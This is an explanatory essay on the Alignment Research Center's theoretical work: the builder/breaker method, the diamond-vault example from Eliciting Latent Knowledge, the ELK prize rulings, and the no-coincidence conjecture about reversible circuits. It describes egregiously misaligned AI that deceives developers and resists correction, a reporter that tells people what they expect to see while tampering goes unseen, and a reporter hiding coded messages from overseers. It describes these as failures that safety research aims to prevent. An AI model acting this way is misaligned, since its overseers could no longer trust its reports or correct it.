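# The gap between formal alignment conjectures and the informal safety goals behind them

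## What were formal conjectures meant to replace?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and adjust the training. In a smaller, theoretical part of the field, researchers ask whether a training method would keep working for systems far more capable than today's. Experiments cannot answer that directly because nobody has such systems to test.

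Theorists at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) at first approached the question by argument. Somebody proposed a training method, and colleagues tried to describe a believable way for it to go wrong. More recently, ARC has put much of its effort into mathematics, including formal conjectures. A formal conjecture is a mathematically precise, unsettled statement offered as a stand-in for an informal claim. Unlike the verdicts of the older method, such a statement is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

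### Looking for a story in which the method fails

The failure that most concerns these theorists arises from how developers train neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network scores better on its training data. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but not the internal procedure the network ends up using to score well. Two different procedures can earn the same score in training and then produce different behaviour in situations the training never covered.

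In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher at ARC, used the term "egregiously misaligned" for an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Such an AI could give the right answers for as long as that served its goals, which makes it different from a model that answers a medical question wrongly only because it never saw the relevant data.

Most ideas for avoiding this outcome rest on guesses about what networks tend to learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted a training algorithm that would work however those facts turned out and need few resources beyond those of ordinary training. Christiano alternated between proposing an algorithm and telling a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model. If the story survived scrutiny, Christiano repaired the algorithm or dropped it. Under this plausibility-based stopping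 rule, the search would succeed when it reached a precisely specified algorithm for which nobody could tell such a story. Christiano put the chance of success at 25 to 50 per cent, and thought failure would also be useful if it turned up a simple hard case that defeats every proposal and helps to show why.

The goal has the form ∃x ∀y P(x, y), meaning that some proposal x avoids egregious misalignment in every plausible world y. Nobody can examine every y, so researchers keep a finite list of the worlds people have thought of so far. They look for an x that works in all of them, then look for a new y where that x fails and add it to the list. Computer scientists use the same loop to build programs that must meet a specification, and a solver can sometimes prove that no counterexample remains, whereas Christiano's version stops when people can't think of another one.

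### A round of the game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the review routine as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a plausible case where that strategy fails. Its running example is a vault.

An AI operates a building full of sensors and actuators that guard a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to them. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect. Yet the predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering, or it could not have predicted the resulting footage.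 Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

The builder starts with the obvious idea of adding a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions in words. The builder would train the reporter on cases simple enough that people are sure of the right answer, and hope it keeps answering honestly in cases that people cannot judge.

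The breaker now describes a world where the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows marking what depends on what, and people reason with a different Bayes net. The builder says that the reporter in this world should translate the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the reporter can search those points for the diamond and answer that it is in a robber's bag. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

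The breaker replies with a second reporter, the human simulator. It uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer. People were sure and right on the training questions, so the simulator gives the same answers as the honest reporter and earns the same score. If people mislabel even a few examples, the training favours the simulator, because it copies their mistakes. Once the system finds a trick that people cannot see, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

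The breaker wins that round, so the builder proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer. The breaker answers with a reporter that checks for all hundred. That reporter passes the training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Later rounds add AI assistants, and the exchange ends at cases where the predictor's basic concepts do not match human ones, a difficulty ARC calls ontology identification.

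### Who decides that a story is plausible

These exchanges don't use probabilities. Christiano and colleagues require a strategy to work in any case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. Their test case, a network that reasons by one tidy Bayes net, meets that standard, though they do not believe a real network will reason that way. Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, makes the same point about worst-case play, and adds that a builder can instead argue for a merely probable conclusion if the builder states the assumptions that make a given counterexample improbable.

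To win, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew better. The breaker can use a case where the diamond has left the room, but not a borderline dispute over what counts as tampering. Either side can also demand more detail. Christiano and colleagues compare their loose style with that of a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could write it out in full. The comparison makes the method sound slightly more rigorous than it is, because a mathematician's informal proof can be expanded into a derivation in an agreed system, whereas nobody can write out every detail of a story about the world.

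The plausibility of a failure story can change under inspection, as one of Christiano's examples shows. In the story, an AI predicts everything, including its own surroundings, by simulating the world atom by atom. This is contradictory, because the computer would have to run a detailed simulation of itself. Christiano then judged that the failure could still occur in a milder version, where the AI's model is somewhat more low-level or alien than human thinking, and continued to treat the problem as real. Anyone can verify the contradiction in the first version, but the judgment about the second rests on Christiano's sense of what could happen.

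The players also have to agree on what they may assume. When every algorithm looked doomed, Christiano allowed adding an assumption about the world and discarding the stories that violate it. His example was the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. Each added assumption makes the builder's task easier, and the method has no rule for how many to permit.

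The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to make these judgments in public in early 2022, when it offered prizes for ideas. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had listed, so that the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. Entrants did not have to solve ELK. A qualifying strategy would earn $5,000, and an especially promising one up to $50,000. ARC kept the final say and warned entrants that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise".

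The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state, on the theory that honest answers carry useful information. The breaker can object that the reporter might pass the second AI a code in its choice of words. ARC held that such channels practically always exist, so this objection assumed nothing new, and it gave proposals that failed this way an honourable mention at most. Other proposals prevented the reporter from using its wording as a code. The breaker then needed a subtler code, hidden in claims that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC judged this to be a substantive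 extra assumption about the world and awarded these proposals prizes.

Both objections are that the reporter smuggles information out, and the difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 depended on how much pessimism the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought each one required. For another family of entries, ARC staff found a counterexample that differed technically from a listed one but had the same structure, and they said it was a little ambiguous whether a prize was due. They also acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

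Entrants had trouble predicting the rulings. In the comment thread under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one posted two outlines that ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered, and asked why they did not qualify. Another asked whether ARC would regard ELK as solved if computing cost did not matter. Every contest needs judges, and ARC ran this one partly to draw newcomers into the problem, but the stopping rule depends on the same decisions even when no money is at stake.

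### The complaint that review can reject anything

An early reader of Christiano's account pointed out that one story seems to defeat every proposal. In the story, an algorithm's designers fail to consider some circumstance, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in that one. The circumstance then arises, and something terrible happens. The story can be told about any algorithm, so a breaker who is allowed to use it can defeat any proposal.

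Christiano replied that a story has to say which rule of thumb the model learned and why that rule leads to disaster in that circumstance. A story counts as plausible if there is some way to fill in all its details consistently with what we know. Since nobody can fill in a billion weights by hand, Christiano would ask for more detail a limited number of times and then concede that the story seemed plausible enough. Christiano agreed that this takes discretion. The reader saw no remaining disagreement but did not feel able to apply the method, and said this reflected the reader's own abilities more than the method. Still, an outsider will find the result hard to check when it takes that much discretion to tell a good objection from an empty one.

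*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related but broader criticism. It objects that a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that advanced AI will kill everyone, lacks the evidence such a claim needs. This objection applies less to ARC's stories, because ARC uses them to test a design, not as forecasts. An engineer can likewise ask whether a bridge would survive a flood without predicting one, but the engineer has an agreed table of flood heights to work from, and ARC has no equivalent for its stories.

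Loose standards can also let a flawed algorithm pass because the people testing it lacked the imagination to find a failure story. Christiano hoped at best for a set of convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, not a proof of safety, and experiments might still turn up problems after that. He also conceded that the problem statement was very imprecise about what makes a story plausible and which assumptions an algorithm may rely on, and he counted this as a reason for scepticism about the whole project. He hoped that a precise problem lay underneath, as had been the case in early cryptography. Alignment Research Center staff have said that the approach may also miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but it lets them consider many ideas quickly.

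### What a formal statement offers

Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on the belief that every surprising behaviour of a neural network has an explanation in the network's structure. Some researchers whom ARC consulted shared that intuition and others did not, and the two groups had few arguments to offer each other. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version, the no-coincidence conjecture, "so that we can at least ask whether or not it's true". The conjecture concerns a simple kind of circuit instead of neural networks.

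In a formal conjecture, "for every" ranges over exactly defined objects, where before it ranged over whatever worlds a breaker could make sound believable. Any competent person can check a proof or disproof line by line, without asking the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a ruling. ARC researchers write that they would like to know if the conjecture is false, since that might make them lose faith that networks are explainable and send them in a new direction. *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives another reason to prefer such questions: alignment work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods is a better candidate for handing over to AI systems than conceptual work.

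A formal statement can be precise without capturing the informal goal. In the vault example, the informal goal is that the reporter tells the truth about the diamond. A formal statement might be that the reporter's answers match the human labels on every example in a given set. That statement is exact and a computer can check it quickly, but it also holds for the human simulator, so we can't use it to determine whether the reporter is truthful. A formal statement is faithful if knowing whether it is true lets us learn what we wanted to know about the informal claim.

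A formal conjecture could be true, and even faithful to the claim it replaces, without making any AI system safe, because that claim was only one part of a longer plan. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Winer lists several other things ARC would need, including a mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

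The other doubt is about the choice of conjecture. Alignment Research Center researchers say they are not committed to their wording and would want to revise it if a clever trick made the statement trivially true. Deciding that a trick is trivial, or that a new wording is better, requires someone to compare a formal statement with an informal claim, and proving the statement is no substitute for that comparison. Making the comparison may take the same kind of judgement that the breaker's stories did.

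## What does the no-coincidence conjecture say?

The no-coincidence conjecture takes its name from a principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023). In that paper, Gowers tried to explain why mathematicians are often confident about statements that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the digits of π. A number is normal if every digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion in the long run, every pair of digits a hundredth, and so on for longer blocks. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but when Gowers wrote, nobody could even rule out that its digits are all 0s and 1s from some point onwards.

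Computation supports the belief but doesn't prove it. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, Michael Kleber recorded in April 2026 that all ten trillion possible thirteen-digit sequences appear within about the first 294.4 trillion digits, but a bias could still begin later. Gowers thinks this is very unlikely, because a bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that showed clearly within the first million digits. The claim that a bias would need a reason is an instance of his no-coincidence principle, that whatever looks like an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it.

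For example, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a millionth of a millionth. This looks like an accident, but number theorists can explain it by writing the number as a sum that begins 640,320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms. An explanation need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mentions Chebyshev's bias, the fact that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes leaving remainder 1. Mathematicians had a heuristic argument for this when ARC wrote, but their only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

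It is less clear which coincidences are outrageous. Six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π, which Gowers found surprising but not surprising enough to demand an explanation. Roughly, he counts an event as outrageous if it was very unlikely beforehand and has a very simple description. The description has to be simple because anyone who allows enough complicated descriptions will find one that fits. For similar reasons, he applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and he spends much of the paper on what "natural" means.

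### Circuits, verifiers and advice strings

ARC's formal version is about Boolean circuits, where we can calculate how unlikely a coincidence is. A Boolean circuit takes in a string of bits (0s and 1s), passes them along wires through gates that each perform a simple operation on a few bits, and outputs another string. A circuit is reversible if every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so running the circuit backwards from its output recovers the input. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips its third bit when the first two are both 1 and otherwise does nothing. Since no two inputs share an output, a reversible circuit with 3n wires rearranges the 2³ⁿ possible strings.

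The coincidence is a property P(C), which a circuit C has if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the n final zeros into ones. A circuit that does nothing lacks it because any input ending in n zeros comes out unchanged.

Anyone can check P(C) by trying all the inputs that end in n zeros, but there are 2²ⁿ of them, which is about a million when n is 10 and about 10⁶⁰ when n is 100. ARC wants a much faster check by a polynomial-time verifier, an algorithm that accepts or rejects within a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the length of what it reads. The verifier reads the circuit and an advice string, extra text meant to point out the structure behind the property.

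The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a single polynomial-time verifier V that meets two requirements:

- For every reversible circuit C that has property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

A verifier could easily meet the first requirement alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything. For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice string could be a statement that each wire passes through exactly one NOT gate, and V could confirm this by reading the circuit. The conjecture requires only that the advice string exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

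ARC also gives a recipe for a random circuit. The circuit has n² layers, and each layer splits the 3n wires into random groups of three. Each group passes through a gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates. ARC thinks the exact recipe probably doesn't matter much, provided the circuits are deep enough to mix the bits well.

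### How unlikely the property is

Suppose that n is 10 and that the circuit rearranges the strings completely at random. An input that ends in ten zeros has 20 free bits, so there are 2²⁰ such inputs, or 1,048,576. Each has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of becoming an output that ends in ten zeros. We should therefore expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of none is

(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

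This calculation treats the inputs as independent, which is slightly wrong because two inputs can't have the same output, but the correction is negligible here. For general n, the same reasoning gives a chance of about e^(−2ⁿ).

By Gowers's test, a small probability that any one circuit has P is not enough, because there are many circuits and some could have P by luck. At n = 10, ARC's recipe allows so many circuits that their number has about 6,400 digits, so even with a chance of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ each, a huge number of them should have P by luck. At n = 20, the number of circuits has about 56,000 digits, but the chance for each one is 1 in a number with about 455,000 digits, so not even one should have P by luck. The small cases do not threaten the conjecture, because V can try every input for circuits below any fixed size.

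Circuits with property P nevertheless exist at every size, since a circuit that flips every bit has P. At n = 20, ARC's recipe produces that circuit with a probability of roughly 1 in a number with 56,000 digits, which is still vastly larger than the chance of getting P by luck. Anyone who finds a large circuit with P therefore has good reason to suspect that structure is responsible. The conjecture makes the stronger claim that every such circuit has structure that one fixed verifier can detect with the help of a short string.

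### The assumption about random circuits

The calculation treats a random reversible circuit as a random permutation, meaning a random rearrangement of all the strings. ARC acknowledges that this understates how often P occurs, as the bit-flipping circuit shows. ARC's justification for using the model is a conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. In other words, no polynomial-time algorithm that can choose inputs and see the outputs is able to tell such a circuit from a truly random permutation. Gowers conjectured this as well, as Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, recount. They describe the question as still wide open, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method of solution. (The P in "P ≠ NP" is the class of efficiently solvable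 problems and has nothing to do with the property P.)

Mathematicians have proved weaker results. A family of random circuits is approximately k-wise independent if the outputs for any k different inputs look almost exactly like k different strings drawn at random. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) proves this for circuits whose gates act on neighbouring wires. The proof requires a depth (the largest number of gates that any wire passes through) that grows roughly as the number of wires times k². *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) arranges the wires in a two-dimensional grid and requires a depth of only about the square root of the number of wires, times k³.

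Even the case k = 2 is enough to prove that P is rare in families of circuits much like ARC's. If the outputs for every pair of inputs are close enough to independent, the number of hits is rarely far from its average of 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound in probability theory, then implies that at most about 1 in 2ⁿ circuits has no hits, which is about one in a thousand for n = 10. This bound is still much weaker than e^(−2ⁿ).

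Pseudorandomness is a much stronger condition than k-wise independence for a fixed k, because an algorithm can test any polynomial number of inputs. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff had conjectured that four-wise independence with a very small error is enough for pseudorandomness when the permutation comes from repeating simple local steps. He and O'Donnell pointed out that this would make random circuits pseudorandom at a depth roughly proportional to the number of wires, a depth ARC's post also mentions.

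*When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) has since shown that this shortcut fails. It constructs a counterexample that is four-wise independent but not pseudorandom, and extends the result to k-wise independence for any constant k. A single step of the construction can act on all the wires at once, as long as each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. The counterexample was designed for this purpose, so it gives little reason to think that ordinary random circuits aren't pseudorandom, but it does remove one argument that they are pseudorandom at such a low depth. ARC's recipe is considerably deeper, with n² layers.

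### The relation to NP = coNP

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" has such a proof. For example, NP includes circuit satisfiability, the question of whether a given circuit with a single output bit has an input that makes it output 1. Such an input proves that the answer is yes. Nobody knows a general way to give an equally short proof that the answer is no. If NP = coNP, such proofs always exist, but most complexity theorists think the two classes differ.

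Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, because a single hit among the 2²ⁿ inputs proves that the answer is no. The Alignment Research Center shows that this question is as hard as any in coNP by building a reversible circuit from an arbitrary satisfiability problem. Let C be a circuit with n input bits and one output bit. The new circuit C′ acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It always leaves x and y unchanged. It flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0 and leaves z unchanged if C(x) = 1. Applying C′ twice restores the original string, so C′ is reversible.

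An input to C′ ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. For such an input, if C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros and the input is a hit. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones and there is no hit. C′ therefore has property P exactly when no x makes C output 1, that is, when C is unsatisfiable. ARC mistakenly writes "satisfiable" here in its footnote. Correcting this gives the result that ARC states in its main text.

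Suppose the second requirement were stricter, so that V had to reject every circuit without property P, whatever the advice string. An accepted string would then prove P(C), and the construction above would turn it into a proof that a circuit is unsatisfiable, which would give NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a verifier this strict exists. ARC describes the change as replacing 99% with 100%. Taken literally, that would be contradictory, because the bit-flipping circuit can come up at random and must have an accepted string. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* avoids this contradiction by applying the second requirement only to random circuits for which P(C) is false. At 99% the two wordings are practically the same, because so few random circuits have property P.

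The remaining 1% makes the verifier's job much easier. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n wires alone and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent pattern. On the scrambled wires, only 2ⁿ strings end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving a hit. The average is therefore one hit, and about 37% of the time there are none. Some of these circuits therefore have property P by chance, and V must accept them. It can accept every circuit whose first n wires are untouched, whether or not P holds, because random circuits rarely have this form. V can likewise accept every circuit built from a satisfiability problem as described above, without determining which problems have solutions.

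For this reason the Alignment Research Center compares an accepted advice string to a heuristic argument. The advice gives compelling evidence that P(C) may be true, but it can be wrong. Such a verifier would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments, much as a proof checker depends on a formal language for proofs.

If NP = coNP, the no-coincidence conjecture is true, so disproving the conjecture would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture may be impossible to prove even if it is true.

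### Why ARC cares about circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is ultimately interested in neural networks. Training gives a network far lower loss, a numerical measure of its errors on the training data, than it would have with random weights. ARC regards this low loss as a very surprising property, comparable to P for a circuit, and wants to find the structure in the network that produces it.

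Training explains only where the weights came from: gradient descent looked for weights with low loss and found some. In the vault example, this explanation would be equally true of the honest direct translator and the human simulator, since both have low loss on the training questions. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how the weights produce the answers.

ARC hopes to give these explanations to algorithms, so people do not have to be able to read them. The algorithms would use them for formally specified tasks, such as flagging outputs that a model produced for an unusual reason or estimating the risk of very rare behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, usually look for descriptions that a person can understand, but ARC thinks it is unsafe to assume that the structures relevant to safety will be understandable in this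 way. ARC also wants to explain all of the network's low loss, which probably means doing without convenient assumptions, such as that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activations.

All this depends on such explanations existing, and ARC is confident that they do because it believes that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. This takes Gowers's principle well beyond the cases he used to support it. Gowers relied on mathematicians' experience with natural statements, whereas the conjecture covers every reversible circuit with property P, including circuits nobody would have a reason to write down. ARC expects even these to have explanations because property P is so unlikely to hold by chance. ARC needs the broader principle because a trained network with billions of weights is not a natural object in Gowers's sense either, but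 centuries of mathematical experience provide less evidence for this principle than for Gowers's. A proof of the conjecture would be good evidence for the broader principle, though only for circuits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a separate version for neural networks.

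## Could the conjecture be true or false for the wrong reasons?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on reversible circuits after discarding simpler versions of the conjecture. Those versions were as precise as the current one, but whether they were true had little to do with whether surprising behaviour has an explanation. ARC's post introducing the conjecture explains what was wrong with two circuit versions. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, has described an even earlier attempt that used graphs.

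### Circuits that always output 1

ARC's first circuit version was about ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The supposed coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. The verifier had to meet the same two requirements as in the current statement.

Suppose that random circuits behaved like random functions, which give 0 or 1 with equal probability on each input. A verifier could then run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if all seven outputs were 1. Every circuit that always outputs 1 passes this test. A random function passes with probability 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128, which is within the permitted 1%. The verifier ignores the advice string and doesn't check why the circuit outputs 1, so the statement would be true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

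Real random circuits cause a different problem. In a layered circuit, each layer of gates computes its values from the layer before. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so two different strings can enter a layer and come out the same, and they then stay the same through every later layer. With enough layers, all the inputs usually merge and the circuit gives one fixed output. ARC points out that some of the most natural ways to generate random circuits mostly produce circuits like this. If 40% of random circuits always output 1, the verifier has to accept that 40% and also reject 99% of random circuits. No verifier can do both, so the statement would be false for a reason that again has nothing to do with explanations.

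### From many output bits to reversible gates

ARC next considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and defined the coincidence as the circuit never outputting n zeros. The sampling trick no longer works here, because a random function sends only about one input in 2ⁿ to the all-zeros string. For n = 100, a verifier would need around 10³⁰ tests on average to find such an input. A few million tests would almost certainly give the same result whether or not the circuit had the property.

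Merging was still a problem. A circuit that outputs the same n-bit string on every input has the new property unless that string is all zeros. So if most random circuits are constant, most of them have the property that was meant to be an outrageous coincidence.

The current conjecture uses reversible gates, which prevent merging, and keeps the previous version's odds of a hit. As far as ARC knows, this fixes both problems, provided that random reversible circuits behave much like random permutations.

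The answer also depends on which gates the circuits may contain. A Toffoli gate changes nothing when all three of its bits are 0, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps the all-zeros string to itself. That is a hit, so no such circuit has property P. If the conjecture covered only these circuits, a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy it. ARC avoids this by drawing from all reversible three-bit gates.

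### Why the triangle version was true

Before working with circuits, ARC tried the principle on graphs, which are points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). These graphs have three groups of n vertices, with edges allowed only between different groups. There are 3n² possible edges, and a random graph contains each with probability p = 1/√n. A triangle needs one vertex from each group and all three edges between them, so the average number of triangles is n³p³ = n^1.5. For n = 10,000, a random graph has about three million edges and a million triangles, and the triangle count has a standard deviation of roughly 2,000.

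Hilton treats a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it has at least about n^(1.75 + ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. This is at least about n^(1 + ε) standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, a count this high would be so unlikely that, for large n, we shouldn't expect even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to reach it. But such graphs do exist, since the graph with every possible edge has n³ triangles.

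The triangle version requires a verifier whose running time is proportional to the number of edges. The advice string is useful only because this limit is so tight. Given polynomial time, the verifier could simply count the triangles. In a typical graph, this takes only about n² steps, because each vertex in one group has roughly √n neighbours in each of the other two, and the verifier checks every pair made of one neighbour from each. For n = 10,000, that is 100 million checks, compared with three million edges.

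Linear algebra gives one way to prove that a suitable verifier exists, using a hint that Hilton offers for a more general case. Record the edges between each pair of groups in an n × n table, with 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge, and call the three tables A, B and C. The number of triangles is tr(ABC), the sum of the diagonal entries of their matrix product. Subtracting p from every entry gives tables A′, B′ and C′, which record departures from the average density. The average density accounts for n^1.5 triangles, and the main contribution from the departures satisfies

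tr(A′B′C′) ≤ ‖A′‖ × ‖B′‖_F × ‖C′‖_F.

Here ‖A′‖ is the largest factor by which A′ can stretch a list of n numbers, and ‖B′‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B′. In a random graph, ‖A′‖ is around n^0.25 and the other two factors are around n^0.75, so the product is around n^1.75. The remaining terms are smaller unless one of the tables has an unusually large stretching factor. So any graph with well over n^1.75 triangles must have too many edges or a table that stretches some list too much.

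The verifier first counts the edges and accepts if there are far too many. Otherwise it reads two lists of numbers from the advice string and goes through the edges once to check that the lists show an unusually large stretching factor. Random graphs almost never have such lists, so both requirements hold.

This makes the principle true for triangles, but only because every large excess comes from uneven edge density on a large scale, which one standard calculation can detect. A computer can find suitable lists quickly by starting from a random list and multiplying repeatedly, so the advice saves little work. ARC had hoped for a setting with many different kinds of reasons and concluded that triangle counting was not rich enough. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. Computing a permanent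 exactly is extremely hard in general, so a property can be hard to calculate without making the principle interesting.

### What the 99% refers to

The current statement uses the figure of 99% mostly for convenience. ARC suspects that the conjecture would still hold if 99% were replaced with all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. De Bona, a reader of ARC's post, noticed that the wording was also ambiguous and asked whether the 99% was meant to cover only circuits for which P is false. If it covers all random circuits, those with property P count toward the 1% that the verifier may accept, and the verifier must accept them. If exactly 1% of random circuits had P, the verifier would have to accept those and no others, which could be as hard as checking P exactly.

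Hilton replied that ARC was happy with either reading, because P is very likely to be extremely rare. Hilton thought ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out to be common, since having P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The results on pairwise independence make it unlikely that P is common for circuits resembling ARC's.

In *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (March 2025), De Bona shows how to raise the 99% using one extra assumption. Suppose a verifier V wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits that lack P, and call these false alarms. Every false alarm has a short certificate, consisting of an advice string that makes V accept the circuit and an input that produces a hit. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is as hard as any problem with short certificates, so a fast translation f can turn each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that has a hit exactly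 when C is a false alarm. De Bona's new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice.

If C has property P, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) has no hits and therefore also has property P. V accepts both circuits. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks P, and V accepts f(C) only if it errs again. Suppose V rejects f(C) for a fraction δ of the false alarms. The error rate then falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × (1 − δ), and after m rounds of the same construction it is 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 1/2, 14 rounds bring it below one in a million.

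The extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, is that some fixed δ above zero is available in every round. De Bona finds this reasonable because the translation can pass through a general satisfiability problem, which would probably destroy whatever structure led V to the wrong answer. But ARC's own method for turning a satisfiability problem into a reversible circuit leaves two of the three blocks of wires unchanged, and the conjecture allows V to accept every circuit of this recognizable form. Such a V would always accept f(C), so δ would be zero unless someone found a different translation. Hilton did not see why the assumption should hold either.

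The construction also slows the verifier down. If translating a circuit takes time proportional to the square of its size, each round can double the exponent in the running-time bound. Fourteen rounds would multiply that exponent by 16,384. The running time would still be polynomial, but no computer could run the verifier on circuits of any interesting size.

A much more efficient construction would threaten the conjecture. There are finitely many circuits of each size, so an error rate smaller than one divided by their number means no errors. A polynomial-time verifier with no errors would give NP = coNP, which ARC thinks is false. In the discussion under *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, De Bona acknowledged that making the construction this efficient would take optimistic assumptions about the translations. Hilton found the less efficient version plausible and said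 that a proof of it without the extra assumption would not greatly reduce Hilton's confidence in the principle. De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, as are many theoretical computer scientists, according to ARC.

### Attempts to find a counterexample

A common objection is that there are so many circuits that some should have P by luck. Hilton agrees that many coincidences need no reason. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck. But P is too improbable for large circuits to have it by luck, as the count for n = 20 showed.

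The verifier must accept large circuits that have P by design, such as the one that flips every bit. It therefore can't satisfy the conjecture trivially by rejecting every large circuit, as that reply might suggest.

Random logical formulas are not a counterexample to the principle, although they can look like one. A formula made of enough random three-variable clauses is almost always unsatisfiable, yet in some standard proof systems the shortest proof of this is usually exponentially long. However, a simple estimate predicts the result. Each clause rules out one eighth of the possible assignments, so with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. Since unsatisfiability is expected, the principle does not require any further reason for it.

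A harder objection to answer is that some true statements have only extremely long proofs in a given formal system, and a circuit might have property P because of one of them. Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument and that the verifier need not treat the advice string as a proof. For example, a circuit might search for a counterexample to a difficult theorem and have P only if there is none. The verifier could accept the circuit because of this unusual form, without knowing whether the theorem is true.

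The critic responded that any fixed verifier will have its own blind spots, and that many facts about computations have no explanation shorter than running the computation. This worry is reasonable, but the critic gives no example of a circuit that has P and is indistinguishable from a random one. Disguising a structured circuit would not be enough to produce an example, because the advice string could contain the key to the disguise, and the conjecture does not require anyone to be able to find that key.

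ARC has also looked at small reversible circuits chosen at random from those that have P, and the structure responsible for P was immediately obvious. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but random sampling mostly finds common kinds of structure, and the conjecture also covers rare and contrived circuits of every size.

### Why a proof may never come

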